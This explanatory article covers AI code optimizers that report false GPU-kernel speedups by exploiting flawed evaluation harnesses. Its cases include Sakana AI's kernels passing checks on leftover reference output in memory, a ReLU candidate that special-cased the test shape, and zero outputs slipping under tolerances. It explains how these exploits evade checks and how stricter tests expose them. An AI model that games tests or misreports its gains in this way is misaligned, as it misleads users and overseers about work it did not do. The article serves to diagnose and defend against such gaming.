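# False performance gains reported by AI systems that exploit flawed evaluation code

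## How AI optimizers are scored and how false gains arise

An AI optimizer improves computer programs by trial and measurement. A language model writes a program, evaluation code runs and scores it, and the optimizer keeps the best-scoring programs and asks the model to improve on them. Engineers use such systems to speed up software, and mathematicians use them to search for constructions that beat known records. One run can produce thousands of programs, far more than anyone will read, so which ones are kept depends almost entirely on the score. If the evaluation code has a flaw, the system can report a false gain, an improvement that disappears once someone fixes the flaw. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its system had produced programs for graphics processors that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"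 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the company's later apology, which said that the system had found loopholes in the evaluation.

### The optimization loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's optimizer, as a generator joined to an evaluator. The generator is a language model that takes some of the better programs found so far and rewrites parts of them. The evaluator is deterministic code, usually supplied by the user, that runs each new program and returns a number. This evaluation code is the harness, and a program the model submits to it is a candidate.

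When the aim is speed, the harness first checks that the candidate is correct. It runs the candidate on some test inputs and compares the output with that of a reference, a trusted program that already does the computation correctly. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so two correct programs can differ in the last digits, and the harness accepts any difference below a set tolerance. If the candidate passes, the harness times it against a baseline, the program it is supposed to beat, and bases the score on that comparison.

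The score feeds back into the next attempt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), where "harness" means the whole search system, including the scoring code, divides the usual cycle into five stages. The system picks one or more parent programs according to their scores, builds a prompt around them, gets a modified program from the model, evaluates it, and stores the program and its score in the database used to pick the next parents. A run typically repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, though some runs are much shorter. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana AI's system, which produced four candidates per round for ten rounds, or 40 for each task. Each prompt showed the model up to five earlier correct candidates, ordered from slowest to fastest.

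Developers also use such scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such training on software patches. As a precaution, a second model examined the patches that passed the tests, and any patch it classed as a successful hack earned zero reward.

Both search and training optimize for the score that the harness returns. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a paper for mathematicians, states that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness."

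### GPU kernels and KernelBench

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Neural networks run on GPUs because they consist largely of operations on big arrays of numbers, called tensors. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one such operation in parallel on the chip. Programmers usually write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs in CUDA, the company's extension of C and C++. Most AI researchers never write kernels themselves. They use PyTorch, a Python library in which a single line of code, such as a matrix multiplication, calls a kernel that experts have already tuned. Kernel writing is a natural task for AI optimizers because a faster kernel saves money and electricity wherever the operation runs, and a computer can check both the kernel's output and its speed.

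*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a public benchmark. It contains 250 pieces of PyTorch code, and a model must write a faster replacement for each. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer might fuse into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures. The PyTorch code serves as both reference and baseline.

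To pass the original correctness check, a candidate had to match the reference on five randomly generated inputs. The shape of the inputs stayed fixed for each task, and only the numbers in them changed. The tolerance was 10^-2, a figure that appears in *The FM Agent* (2025), whose developers tightened it to 10^-4 for their own tests. For timing, the KernelBench harness ran each program three times to warm up the processor and then took the mean of 100 timed runs. From the two means it computed the speedup:

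speedup = baseline time / candidate time

If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds, a candidate that takes 1 has a speedup of 2x, and one that takes 4 has a speedup of 0.5x, which means it is slower than the baseline. The benchmark's summary score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup exceeds p. A model's fast_1 is the share of tasks on which its program is correct and faster than the baseline.

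To check whether five inputs are enough, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels with five inputs and with 100. The 50 kernels that were right on all five inputs were also right on all 100, and the 19 that gave wrong values on the five also gave wrong values on all 100. The other 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape. This is decent evidence that five inputs catch ordinary bugs. It is much weaker evidence about a kernel that happens to work for the kind of input the harness generates, because more inputs from the same generator would miss the same errors. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input, so a harness that relies on tests can check only a sample.

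The benchmark can also give models feedback. When DeepSeek-R1 received error messages and timing data over ten turns, its fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 36% to 72%. Such feedback makes optimizers useful, but it can also steer a model towards a flaw in the harness.

### Reward hacking and exploits

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the designers wanted the score to measure. An exploit is the specific way a candidate benefits from a flaw in the harness. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that one AlphaEvolve user found the system had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length" for it. When a harness measures the length of such a list, it gets whatever number the candidate's code supplies.

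Neither term implies intent. Evolutionary search, which mutates programs blindly and keeps the highest-scoring ones, produced exploits well before anyone combined it with a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from that field. In one group, the scoring function did not express what the experimenter wanted, and in another, the search found and used unknown bugs in software or hardware.

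Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish a proxy reward, which the system optimizes, from the true reward, and call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all stochastic policies (all ways of acting, including those that involve chance), this holds only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of rewards do exist. The theorem concerns reward functions in reinforcement learning and does not transfer directly to evaluation code. Engineers also use the term "reward hacking" more loosely, to include cases where the score rises but real performance does not change.

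### Five sources of a wrong number

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists several distinct mechanisms under "reward hacking", including fitting the visible tests and tampering with the environment in which the tests run. A reported speedup can also be wrong without any hacking, so anyone judging one needs to distinguish an exploit from an ordinary measurement error, a weak baseline, a shortcut valid only for the tested inputs, and a fabricated report.

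*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind the benchmark, describes an exploit in which some candidates compute nothing. They pass because the harness reads their output from memory where the reference implementation has just left the right answer. Their running time is close to zero, so the measured speedup is enormous. These candidates fail once the flaw is repaired.

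Measurement errors can affect even candidates that don't exploit the evaluation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence reports that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-center GPU. In tasks this short, starting the kernel can take much longer than the computation itself, so the ratio of the two running times reveals little about which kernel is better. To fix this, the group enlarged the inputs, which raised the running time of one task, the ReLU function, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

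A speedup over a weak baseline can mislead even when the timing is accurate and the candidate is correct. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of TF32, a mode on recent NVIDIA GPUs that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. A PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code. The KernelBench baseline left it off, so a candidate that did little more than turn it on could show a large speedup while running no faster than what a competent user would already have had.

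The best example of a shortcut that works only on the tested inputs also involves the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone. The harness that Zhang and colleagues examined drew its inputs from the range 0 to 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. A candidate from the model GPT-5.5 checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The harness recorded a 374x speedup. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems right, but the weakness was in the choice of inputs rather than in how the harness ran or timed the code, so it needs a different fix. They added tests, hidden from the model, that use the same inputs scaled up, scaled down and reversed in sign.

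False gains are harder to distinguish from legitimate optimization than the 374x case suggests. A kernel that works only for matrices of one size is also narrow, but Zhang and colleagues accept it because specializing to a known shape is normal practice in CUDA. What counts as a false gain therefore depends on which inputs the program will receive in use, and a claim that doesn't specify them is hard to assess. A headline average can also combine the effects of several faults. With both the faster baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. Zhang and colleagues counted 21.2% of the tasks on which the baseline mattered and 11.6% on which the additional inputs did.

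A fabricated report differs from all of these because the number it gives was never measured. In a plain search loop, the harness records the score, which leaves little room for fabrication. The problem arises when an AI agent runs its own experiments and writes up the results. Judging a speedup from a search loop therefore mostly means ruling out exploits, measurement errors, weak baselines and narrow shortcuts.

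### Why search makes a rare flaw matter

Suppose that honest candidates reach at most 2x on some task, and that 1% of candidates trigger a flaw that scores 100x. Someone who picked a candidate at random would get a false one 1% of the time. An optimizer keeps the highest score, so a single false candidate anywhere in the run is enough to win. If each candidate triggers the flaw with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the best of n candidates is false is

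1 - (1 - p)^n

For 40 candidates, 0.99^40 is about 0.67, so the probability that the winner is false is about 33%. This probability passes 50% at 69 candidates and is about 95% at 300.

| Share of candidates that trigger the flaw | One candidate | Best of 40 | Best of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 33% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 87% | over 99.9% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured, and they assume that candidates are independent. That is certainly false for a real optimizer, because candidates descend from one another. Before any candidate has triggered the flaw, this may lower the risk, since 40 closely related candidates explore less than 40 fresh attempts would. Afterwards it raises the number of false candidates, because the candidate that exploits the flaw gets the top score and becomes a parent, and its descendants inherit the exploit.

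Selecting the fastest candidate also inflates measured speedups through ordinary timing noise, but only slightly. Ouyang and colleagues found that repeated timings of the same program varied by less than 3% of the mean. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 runs shrinks a 3% spread to 0.3%, and the luckiest of 40 equally fast candidates would look less than 1% faster than it is. Noise of that kind can blur the difference between a 1.00x and a 1.01x speedup, but it cannot make an unimproved program look 100x faster.

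Ishibashi and colleagues saw the effect of selection when they tested the problem of packing 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best real solutions reach about 2.636, and because the total area of the circles cannot exceed 1, the sum cannot exceed about 2.88. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no filter for exploits, the best recorded score was above 10^10. A second model that screened the candidates flagged 7.8% of them in one configuration, which averaged 338 programs per run, and 16.6% in another, which averaged 568. At these rates, by the formula, a false winner is practically certain.

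Ishibashi and colleagues also warn that one exploit can dominate the selection of parents and make the rest of the search worthless. In their own runs, the flaw spoiled the choice of the winner but apparently not the search. After they threw out every score above 3, the unfiltered runs still contained a packing that scored 2.63599, the same as the best filtered run. However, two runs per configuration on a single problem are too few to settle the question.

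More search does not eliminate false gains. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build software against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two pass rates did not close as the agents took more steps, and the worst gaps often widened. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, although ordinary bugs would also produce one. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

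Training on the scores can make the problem worse than search alone does. An exploit that scores highest in a search affects only the candidates in that run, whereas rewarding an exploit in training changes the model and makes similar exploits more likely on later tasks. The 1% in the illustration would therefore rise.

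## The hundredfold speedup claim of February 2025

Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025 and published its kernels along with its claims, so readers could test them. Readers ran some of the kernels and found that one of the most impressive was slower than the PyTorch code it was supposed to beat. The company apologized for its results on 22 February.

### The system and its claims

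The AI CUDA Engineer takes a piece of PyTorch code and tries to produce a faster CUDA kernel that does the same job. In the February paper, Lange and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that receives everything it needs, such as a network's weights, as explicit inputs.
2. A model translates that function into CUDA. If the kernel doesn't compile or returns wrong numbers, another model call summarizes the error and the translator tries again, up to ten times. The best model passed the correctness check on about 92% of the 250 KernelBench tasks.
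3. An evolutionary search looks for faster versions, with 40 candidates per task. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) write them, and profilers, tools that record where a program spends its time, provide feedback on the correct ones.
4. An archive stores the finished kernels. When a new task comes in, the system looks up kernels for similar tasks and puts them in the prompt as examples.

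The archive helped with 6 of 15 tasks on which translation had failed. It can also carry an exploit from one task to the next, because a kernel that won by using the exploit can become an example answer for the later task.

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the announcement as reporting speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. The median speedups in the paper were much smaller. The system "successfully" optimized 186 of the 250 tasks, meaning that it at least matched PyTorch's speed, and the median speedup on those 186 was 1.52x. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34x.

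Only four of the kernels highlighted in the paper exceeded a 10x speedup, and three of those exceeded 50x. The announcement therefore advertised a few extreme results from a system whose typical gain was about a third. Extreme results can be real, since some operations leave more room for improvement than others. But they are also the most likely to come from a search exploiting a flaw in the harness, so they deserved the most checking.

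Sakana AI also released the archive, which held 30,615 kernels. Lange and colleagues called 17,481 of these "verified" and suggested that others train models on them, but the label meant only that the kernels had passed the harness's correctness check.

### How readers traced the fault

A reader who posts on X as main_horse retimed a kernel with a claimed speedup of 150x. It ran three times slower than PyTorch, so the claim was too high by a factor of roughly 450.

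A timing error would not explain why the kernel had passed the correctness check, so main_horse ran the reference and the candidate in both orders. The candidate's output matched the reference's only when the reference ran first.

This run-order test is easy to run and very informative because a kernel's output should depend only on its inputs. A correct candidate passes whichever program runs first. If it passes only after the reference has run, it is relying on something the reference left behind. main_horse suspected that the candidate was getting the reference's result from reused memory.

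Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reached the same conclusion about the speedup by pasting the kernel's code into o3-mini-high, one of OpenAI's models, and asking what was wrong with it. Within seconds, the model answered that the code contained a subtle bug and that the 150x speedup was an artifact.

Beyer also pointed to two warning signs that Sakana AI should have noticed. One was that the kernel was simple CUDA code, which has almost no chance of beating the matrix routines that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years, let alone of running 150 times faster. Lange and colleagues had themselves observed that matrix multiplication was hard to speed up because the existing routines were already so well tuned.

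The company had also benchmarked the kernel twice and obtained very different results. The February paper has similar inconsistencies. For one sequence of operations (a 3D convolution, a normalization and an average), a table gives a speedup of 112x for the kernel produced by translation and 85x for the version produced by the subsequent speed search. A chart in the same paper gives up to 129x for the second version. A search for speed shouldn't end with a kernel slower than the one it started from, and speedups this large and inconsistent are a reason to check the code.

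Random noise is unlikely to explain the speedup, because Sakana AI averaged its timings over 2,000 runs, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). Averaging makes a measurement more precise, but it doesn't show whether the program did the work.

### How leftover memory produces a correct answer

The exploit depends on how PyTorch manages GPU memory. Requesting new memory from the graphics driver is slow, so PyTorch keeps the blocks a program has finished with and reuses them, without erasing them, when the program next needs one of a suitable size. Kernels normally request an uncleared output array, because a correct kernel overwrites every element and clearing the array first would waste time.

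Suppose the right answer to some task is the three numbers 3, 8 and 5, and the harness runs the reference first:

1. The reference computes 3, 8 and 5 and stores them in a block of GPU memory.
2. The program releases the block, but the numbers stay in it.
3. The candidate requests an output array of the same size and receives that block.
4. The candidate writes nothing to the array, or fills in only part of it, and returns it.
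5. The harness compares the array with the reference's answer and finds no difference.

The harness still needs the reference's answer for the last step, so the leftover must be a second copy. This can happen in at least two ways. The harness may copy the reference's output elsewhere and release the original, or the reference may produce the answer twice. For example, a reference might multiply two lower triangular matrices (grids of numbers with only zeros above the diagonal) and then, to be safe, set everything above the diagonal of the product to zero. The product already has zeros there, so the intermediate array that PyTorch frees contains the complete right answer.

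The usual ways of making tests stricter don't catch this exploit. A tighter tolerance doesn't help because the leftover numbers match the reference output exactly. More random inputs don't help because the reference runs again on each one and leaves the new correct answer behind. A hidden test also misses the exploit if it runs the reference first.

Leftover memory can also make ordinary bugs look like speedups. For example, a kernel with a mistake in its launch settings might fill only a tenth of its output. The check would reject it if the memory had been cleared, but leftover memory already holds correct values for the other nine tenths, so the kernel passes. Because it does only a tenth of the work, it may well run faster than the version without the mistake. The model that wrote it doesn't need to know anything about the harness, because once it makes such a mistake, the selection process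 can favor the faulty kernel for its speed.

Passing the run-order test in both directions is weaker evidence than failing it. If the harness repeats a trial on the same inputs, the correct answer from the first round may still be in memory during the second, even when the candidate goes first each time. The safest version starts a new process and runs the candidate before anything else has computed the answer. The test also misses exploits that don't involve memory, such as the 374x ReLU candidate, which returned its input unchanged and would pass in either order.

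The leftover answer explains how a wrong kernel passed the check, but it doesn't fully explain how a kernel could look 150 times faster in one measurement and three times slower in another. A kernel that skips its work should look fast in both. Sakana AI later wrote that it had strengthened its "runtime profiling harness" as well as its correctness check, so the timing may have been faulty too.

### The apology and the revised paper

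Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a Japanese wiki page, reproduces Sakana AI's statement of 22 February and reactions to it. The company thanked main_horse and acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that worked "in a number of cases". It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had since closed many of these loopholes and promised a revised paper.

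A revised version of the February paper, which still carries its original date, also credits main_horse. In it, Lange and colleagues write that the exploit let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". They kept the main results, and the abstract still includes the 186 tasks, the 1.52x median and the speedups of at least 50x.

Neither document gives a count for the "small percentage", and its significance depends on what the percentage refers to. If the exploit affected 1% of the 17,481 kernels that passed, about 175 of them would be false, a minor flaw in an archive of that size. But the published speedups come from the fastest of 40 candidates on each task, and at a rate of 1% per candidate, the earlier calculation gives a false winner on about a third of the tasks.

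Sakana AI soon lowered its expectations. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarizes a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha, citing preliminary results, expected the real improvement to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1x to 2x. The medians in the February paper fall within this range, so its typical result may still hold even though the hundredfold claim did not.

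The same summary describes the original claim as a hundredfold speedup of training, but Lange and colleagues timed only the forward pass, in which a network turns an input into an output. Training also needs a backward pass to compute how to adjust the weights.

### Did the system cheat?

Sakana AI wrote that its system had found a way to "cheat", putting the word in quotation marks, and many people repeated it. Clark inaccurately compared the system to someone who marks their own homework and awards a high score without testing anything. The harness did test the candidate's output, but the test passed because the array it examined already contained the right answer.

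Other readers thought that the wording shifted the blame from the company to its software. Shane Gu, an AI researcher, complained in a reaction collected on Scrapbox that Sakana AI had announced its results with great fanfare without carrying out even basic tests. A user called kyo_takano took a milder view, explaining that the harness used matching outputs as a proxy for equivalent computations and that a CUDA kernel's unexpected behavior let the previous result pass. On this account, the defect was unintended and could only be discovered afterwards.

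The last part of that defense is hard to accept. Swapping two lines of the test would have exposed the defect before publication, and so would asking whether a simple matrix kernel could plausibly run 150 times faster than NVIDIA's own. Lange and colleagues also knew about this kind of problem, since they write that they occasionally saw models exploit weak correctness tests during their experiments, and that they checked their top kernels for trivial or exploitative code.

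Sakana AI may already have encountered this exploit. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes, below a later apology, the original article, which reports that the company discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. It isn't clear whether the company discovered this before the release, which would make the release much harder to excuse, or whether the article reflects a first response to main_horse.

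Nothing in the public record shows that any of the models understood the harness or planned to deceive, and the false speedup could have arisen without either. Sakana AI published results from a faulty harness, and its search had selected for code that exploited the fault, so "a bug in the harness" is an incomplete description.

Whether people blame the system or the harness also affects how they try to fix the problem. Those who think the system cheated will look for a more honest model or a sterner prompt, while those who think the harness was broken will repair it, as Sakana AI then did.

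### The September 2025 paper

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the company's fuller answer in September, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of their system, with newer models, on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench. The average speedup was 3.13x, well above that of Kevin-32B, which another team had trained specifically to write kernels. When they looked more closely, they attributed much of the speedup to loopholes in the benchmark. The average fell to 1.49x after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

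They based their criteria on earlier work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which had found about 40 problematic tasks. They excluded a task if its outputs all lay between -0.01 and 0.01, if its outputs barely varied across random seeds or along the output array, or if changing the input hardly affected them. In all these cases, a candidate can skip most of the computation and still produce outputs within the tolerance. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for tasks whose PyTorch code was needlessly slow. In February, Lange and colleagues had cited METR's filtering but kept every task to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

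All three of the February results above 50x concern tasks that are on the list of exclusions:

| Operation | Speedup in February | Problem with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 57x | Inefficient baseline |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, addition, softmax, tanh | 84x | Output does not depend on the input |
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 85x | Output hardly depends on the input |

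A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it just scales each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch baseline built the full matrix and ran a general matrix multiplication, which takes N times as many multiplications as necessary for a diagonal of length N. The kernel that Lange and colleagues published in September scales the rows directly, gives the correct result, and runs 51 times faster than the baseline. A PyTorch user could get much the same speedup by rewriting one line of the original code.

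The second task is stranger. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(x_i) = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + ... + e^(x_n))

In this task the list has only one entry, so the result is e^x / e^x, which is 1 for any x. The final output is therefore always tanh(1), or about 0.76, times a fixed scaling factor, and the computationally intensive convolution before it has no effect. The kernel in the September paper has a speedup of 124x. Its code contains all the loops of a convolution, but it never uses their result and writes the constant instead. Compilers normally delete calculations whose results are unused, so the loops probably never run. Someone skimming the code could easily mistake it for a complete implementation.

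Lange and colleagues call both of these "cheating" kernels, which seems too harsh for the first and debatable for the second. Both return the right output for every input of the specified shape. The fault lies in the tasks, which require much less computation than they appear to. A 124x speedup on such a task is real in the narrowest sense, but it is useless to anyone who wants a faster convolution.

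For the same reason, the fall from 3.13x to 1.49x doesn't mean that half of the gain came from broken kernels. The exclusion lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks, and for about 60 of these the only objection is the slow baseline. If both figures are simple averages over tasks, the excluded ones must have averaged about 5.2x:

(200 × 3.13 - 112 × 1.49) / 88 ≈ 5.2

A better baseline would remove some, but not all, of that 5.2x, and excluding the tasks doesn't show how much. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the February kernels had benefited from leftover memory, because the September figures come from new kernels.

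To replace the flawed tasks, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and several input configurations, measures running time in more than one way, and includes backward passes. The tasks come from networks that people use, such as the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. The speedups on it are at most about 2.5x for forward passes, and smaller for backward passes. On input sizes that the search had not optimized for, the kernels for a ResNet block kept their advantage, but those for two simpler operations lost some of theirs.

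The original announcement's URL now leads to the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The abstract states that "existing kernel generation benchmarks" have exploitable loopholes, and mentions neither the hundredfold claim nor its withdrawal.

### A second look at the archive

The February kernels remained available for download, and in March 2026 Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA re-examined them. The team wanted to compare its optimizer with Sakana AI's on 59 KernelBench problems chosen for their relevance to language models, and first needed to know which of Sakana AI's kernels were legitimate.

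For each problem, they took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and asked a language model to review its code. The model could accept the kernel, with or without minor issues, or reject it. It rejected kernels that gamed the benchmark, for instance by skipping part of the computation, and those that merely called existing PyTorch routines and contained no custom kernel. After a rejection, they moved on to the next fastest kernel until the model accepted one or no kernels were left. Their own experiments also used a detector for running times below the hardware limit, but this review did not.

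Two of the 59 problems had no correct kernel in the archive. For 52 of the other 57, the reviewer eventually accepted a kernel, 24 of them with minor issues. For the remaining five it rejected every one, with a final verdict of gaming in two cases and of PyTorch calls in three. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x. (In a geometric mean, one kernel at 2x and another at 0.5x average out to 1x.)

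The reviewer passed 52 of the 450 kernels and rejected the other 398, or 88%, but most of the rejections may come from very few problems. The archive holds an average of about 70 correct kernels per task, so the five problems on which it ran out could account for some 350 rejections. Many of the rejected kernels may also have been correct PyTorch calls, which Hari and colleagues excluded because they were studying custom kernels.

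The 1.13x figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.52x in the February paper. The 1.52x is a median over tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch, while the 1.13x also includes kernels that were slower. The review does show that an archive advertised with speedups of 10 to 100 times yields a gain of about 13% on a sensible selection of problems, even if one accepts Sakana AI's own timings.

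Hari and colleagues had to accept those timings because they read the kernels without running them. A language model can recognize a kernel that returns a constant or omits a step, but it may well miss a small error in the launch settings that leaves most of the output unwritten. That error shows up only when someone runs the kernel without the correct answer already in memory.

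## Checking that the output is computed and correct

A wrong candidate can pass the correctness check even after the leftover answer is cleared from memory. The check compares two sets of rounded numbers on a handful of inputs, so it misses errors that are smaller than the tolerance or that appear only on untested inputs.

### The comparison rule

Most harnesses for GPU kernels compare outputs with PyTorch's allclose function. As Sarkar (2026) explains in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, it accepts a candidate's number a as a match for the reference's number b if

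|a - b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

Here atol is an absolute tolerance, the same for every number, and rtol is a relative tolerance, which allows larger errors on larger numbers. Every number in the output must pass. The updated KernelBench sets both to 10^-4. If the correct value is 2, the candidate may be off by 0.0003. If the correct value is 0.000002, it may be off by just over 0.0001, which is 50 times the value itself.

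Fast kernels add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which changes the rounding, so even a tolerance of 10^-4 rejects some correct programs. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for a task in which each output is the sum of about a million products. It failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1, as KernelBench inputs usually do, the sums were about 260,000 and the error was about 0.02%, above the 0.01% tolerance. A summation method that tracks and corrects rounding errors reduced the difference to about 0.03.

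Zhang and colleagues chose a tolerance of 10^-3 because rounding error in a sum of a million terms can reach about 10^-4. When they tried a stricter tolerance, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, even though its kernels were no faster. The average covered only solved tasks, and the stricter tolerance had mostly excluded tasks with long sums, where GPT-5.5's kernels tended to be slow.

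### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

When the right answers are tiny, the absolute tolerance covers almost any mistake. KernelBench's softmax task is the clearest case that Martínez and Sorensen found. Each row contains 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Since e^x lies between 1 and e for each of these numbers, the sum in softmax's denominator is at least 393,216, and no output can exceed

e / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007

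The tolerance is 0.0001, so a candidate that fills its output with zeros passes for every random seed. A kernel that skipped half of the output positions also passed, as did one that stored every value one place too far to the right.

Skipping output saves time roughly in proportion to the amount skipped. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that one of their own kernels scored a 283x speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output. If running time depended only on the amount written, the kernel would be about 333 times faster, so the missing work accounts for nearly all of the speedup.

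Developers of a test harness can fix this by making the outputs large compared with the tolerance. For softmax, shorter rows or inputs between 0 and 10 would do this. Developers can also set a separate tolerance for each task. To find the affected tasks, they can submit an array of zeros for every task and see where it passes.

On a few tasks, an output of all zeros passes because it is correct. One Level 2 task replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero, so its output is always zero. Zhang and colleagues found three such tasks by running all 250 references with three random seeds on each of four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on these tasks and scored speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks because a test cannot reject a correct answer, whatever inputs or tolerance it uses.

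### Inputs from a narrow range

The ReLU candidate with the 374x speedup, which returned its input unchanged, made large errors on negative numbers, but the harness never supplied any. On three numbers, the standard test and a negated version of it look like this:

| Input | Correct output | Candidate's output | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0 |
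| -0.2, -0.7, -0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | -0.2, -0.7, -0.5 | 0.7 |

On the real task, which has 1.6 billion numbers, the largest difference after negation was 1.0, a thousand times the tolerance.

The candidate called a working ReLU kernel for every shape except the tested one, 4,096 rows by 393,216 columns. A harness that varied the shape but kept the numbers positive would therefore have accepted it. KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 had both the shape and the range of values. Zhang and colleagues call the hack deliberate. The shape condition ties the shortcut to the test, but it can't show whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

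Their hidden tests multiply the standard inputs by four different factors:

- 1, which repeats the standard test
- 3, which exposes overflow and errors that grow with the size of the numbers
- 0.01, which exposes errors near zero, such as division by a very small variance
- -1, which exposes shortcuts that depend on the sign

A candidate must pass all four checks. The harness still times the candidate only on the original inputs, so the speedups remain comparable with earlier KernelBench results. Whole numbers and zeros stay unchanged, so a triangular matrix remains triangular.

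Negation caught the most failures. With the original baseline, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup on Level 1 from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the faster baseline lowered it further. The ReLU kernel accounts for only part of the drop to 1.17x. The average is a geometric mean over about 99 tasks, so replacing that kernel's 374x result with 1x would lower it only to about 1.29x. Across all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 26 of the 100 Level 1 tasks had at least one kernel that passed the standard test but failed a hidden one.

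Some of these failures are ordinary bugs. For one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When the two are nearly equal, the subtraction leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but 0.236 on the tripled inputs and 0.089 on the shrunken ones.

Narrow test inputs may also explain a result in *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a kernel for each Level 1 task and retried until it passed KernelBench's tests. Two of the kernels that passed, for the functions ELU and hardtanh, were empty. Both functions leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so a program that launched an empty kernel and returned its input would have passed at any numerical tolerance. *RESOLVE* instead attributes the two passes to the tests' tolerance.

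Rescaling the inputs can still miss errors, because it preserves whatever pattern they have or lack. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for a loss function that multiplies each entry of a large array by its column's label, which is +1 or -1. The kernel used the row's label instead, and scored 8.3x. It passed all four hidden tests because the task's only output is an average over a billion entries, and for independent random numbers that average is almost the same with either label. An input with some structure, such as larger numbers in the columns labelled +1, would have exposed the mistake.

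Testing with more random inputs adds very little. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested 838 published AI-generated kernels, 227 of them from Sakana AI's archive. Five random inputs rejected 177 kernels, and 32 rejected 179. The same number of inputs, chosen from boundary cases such as zeros and extreme magnitudes, rejected 309.

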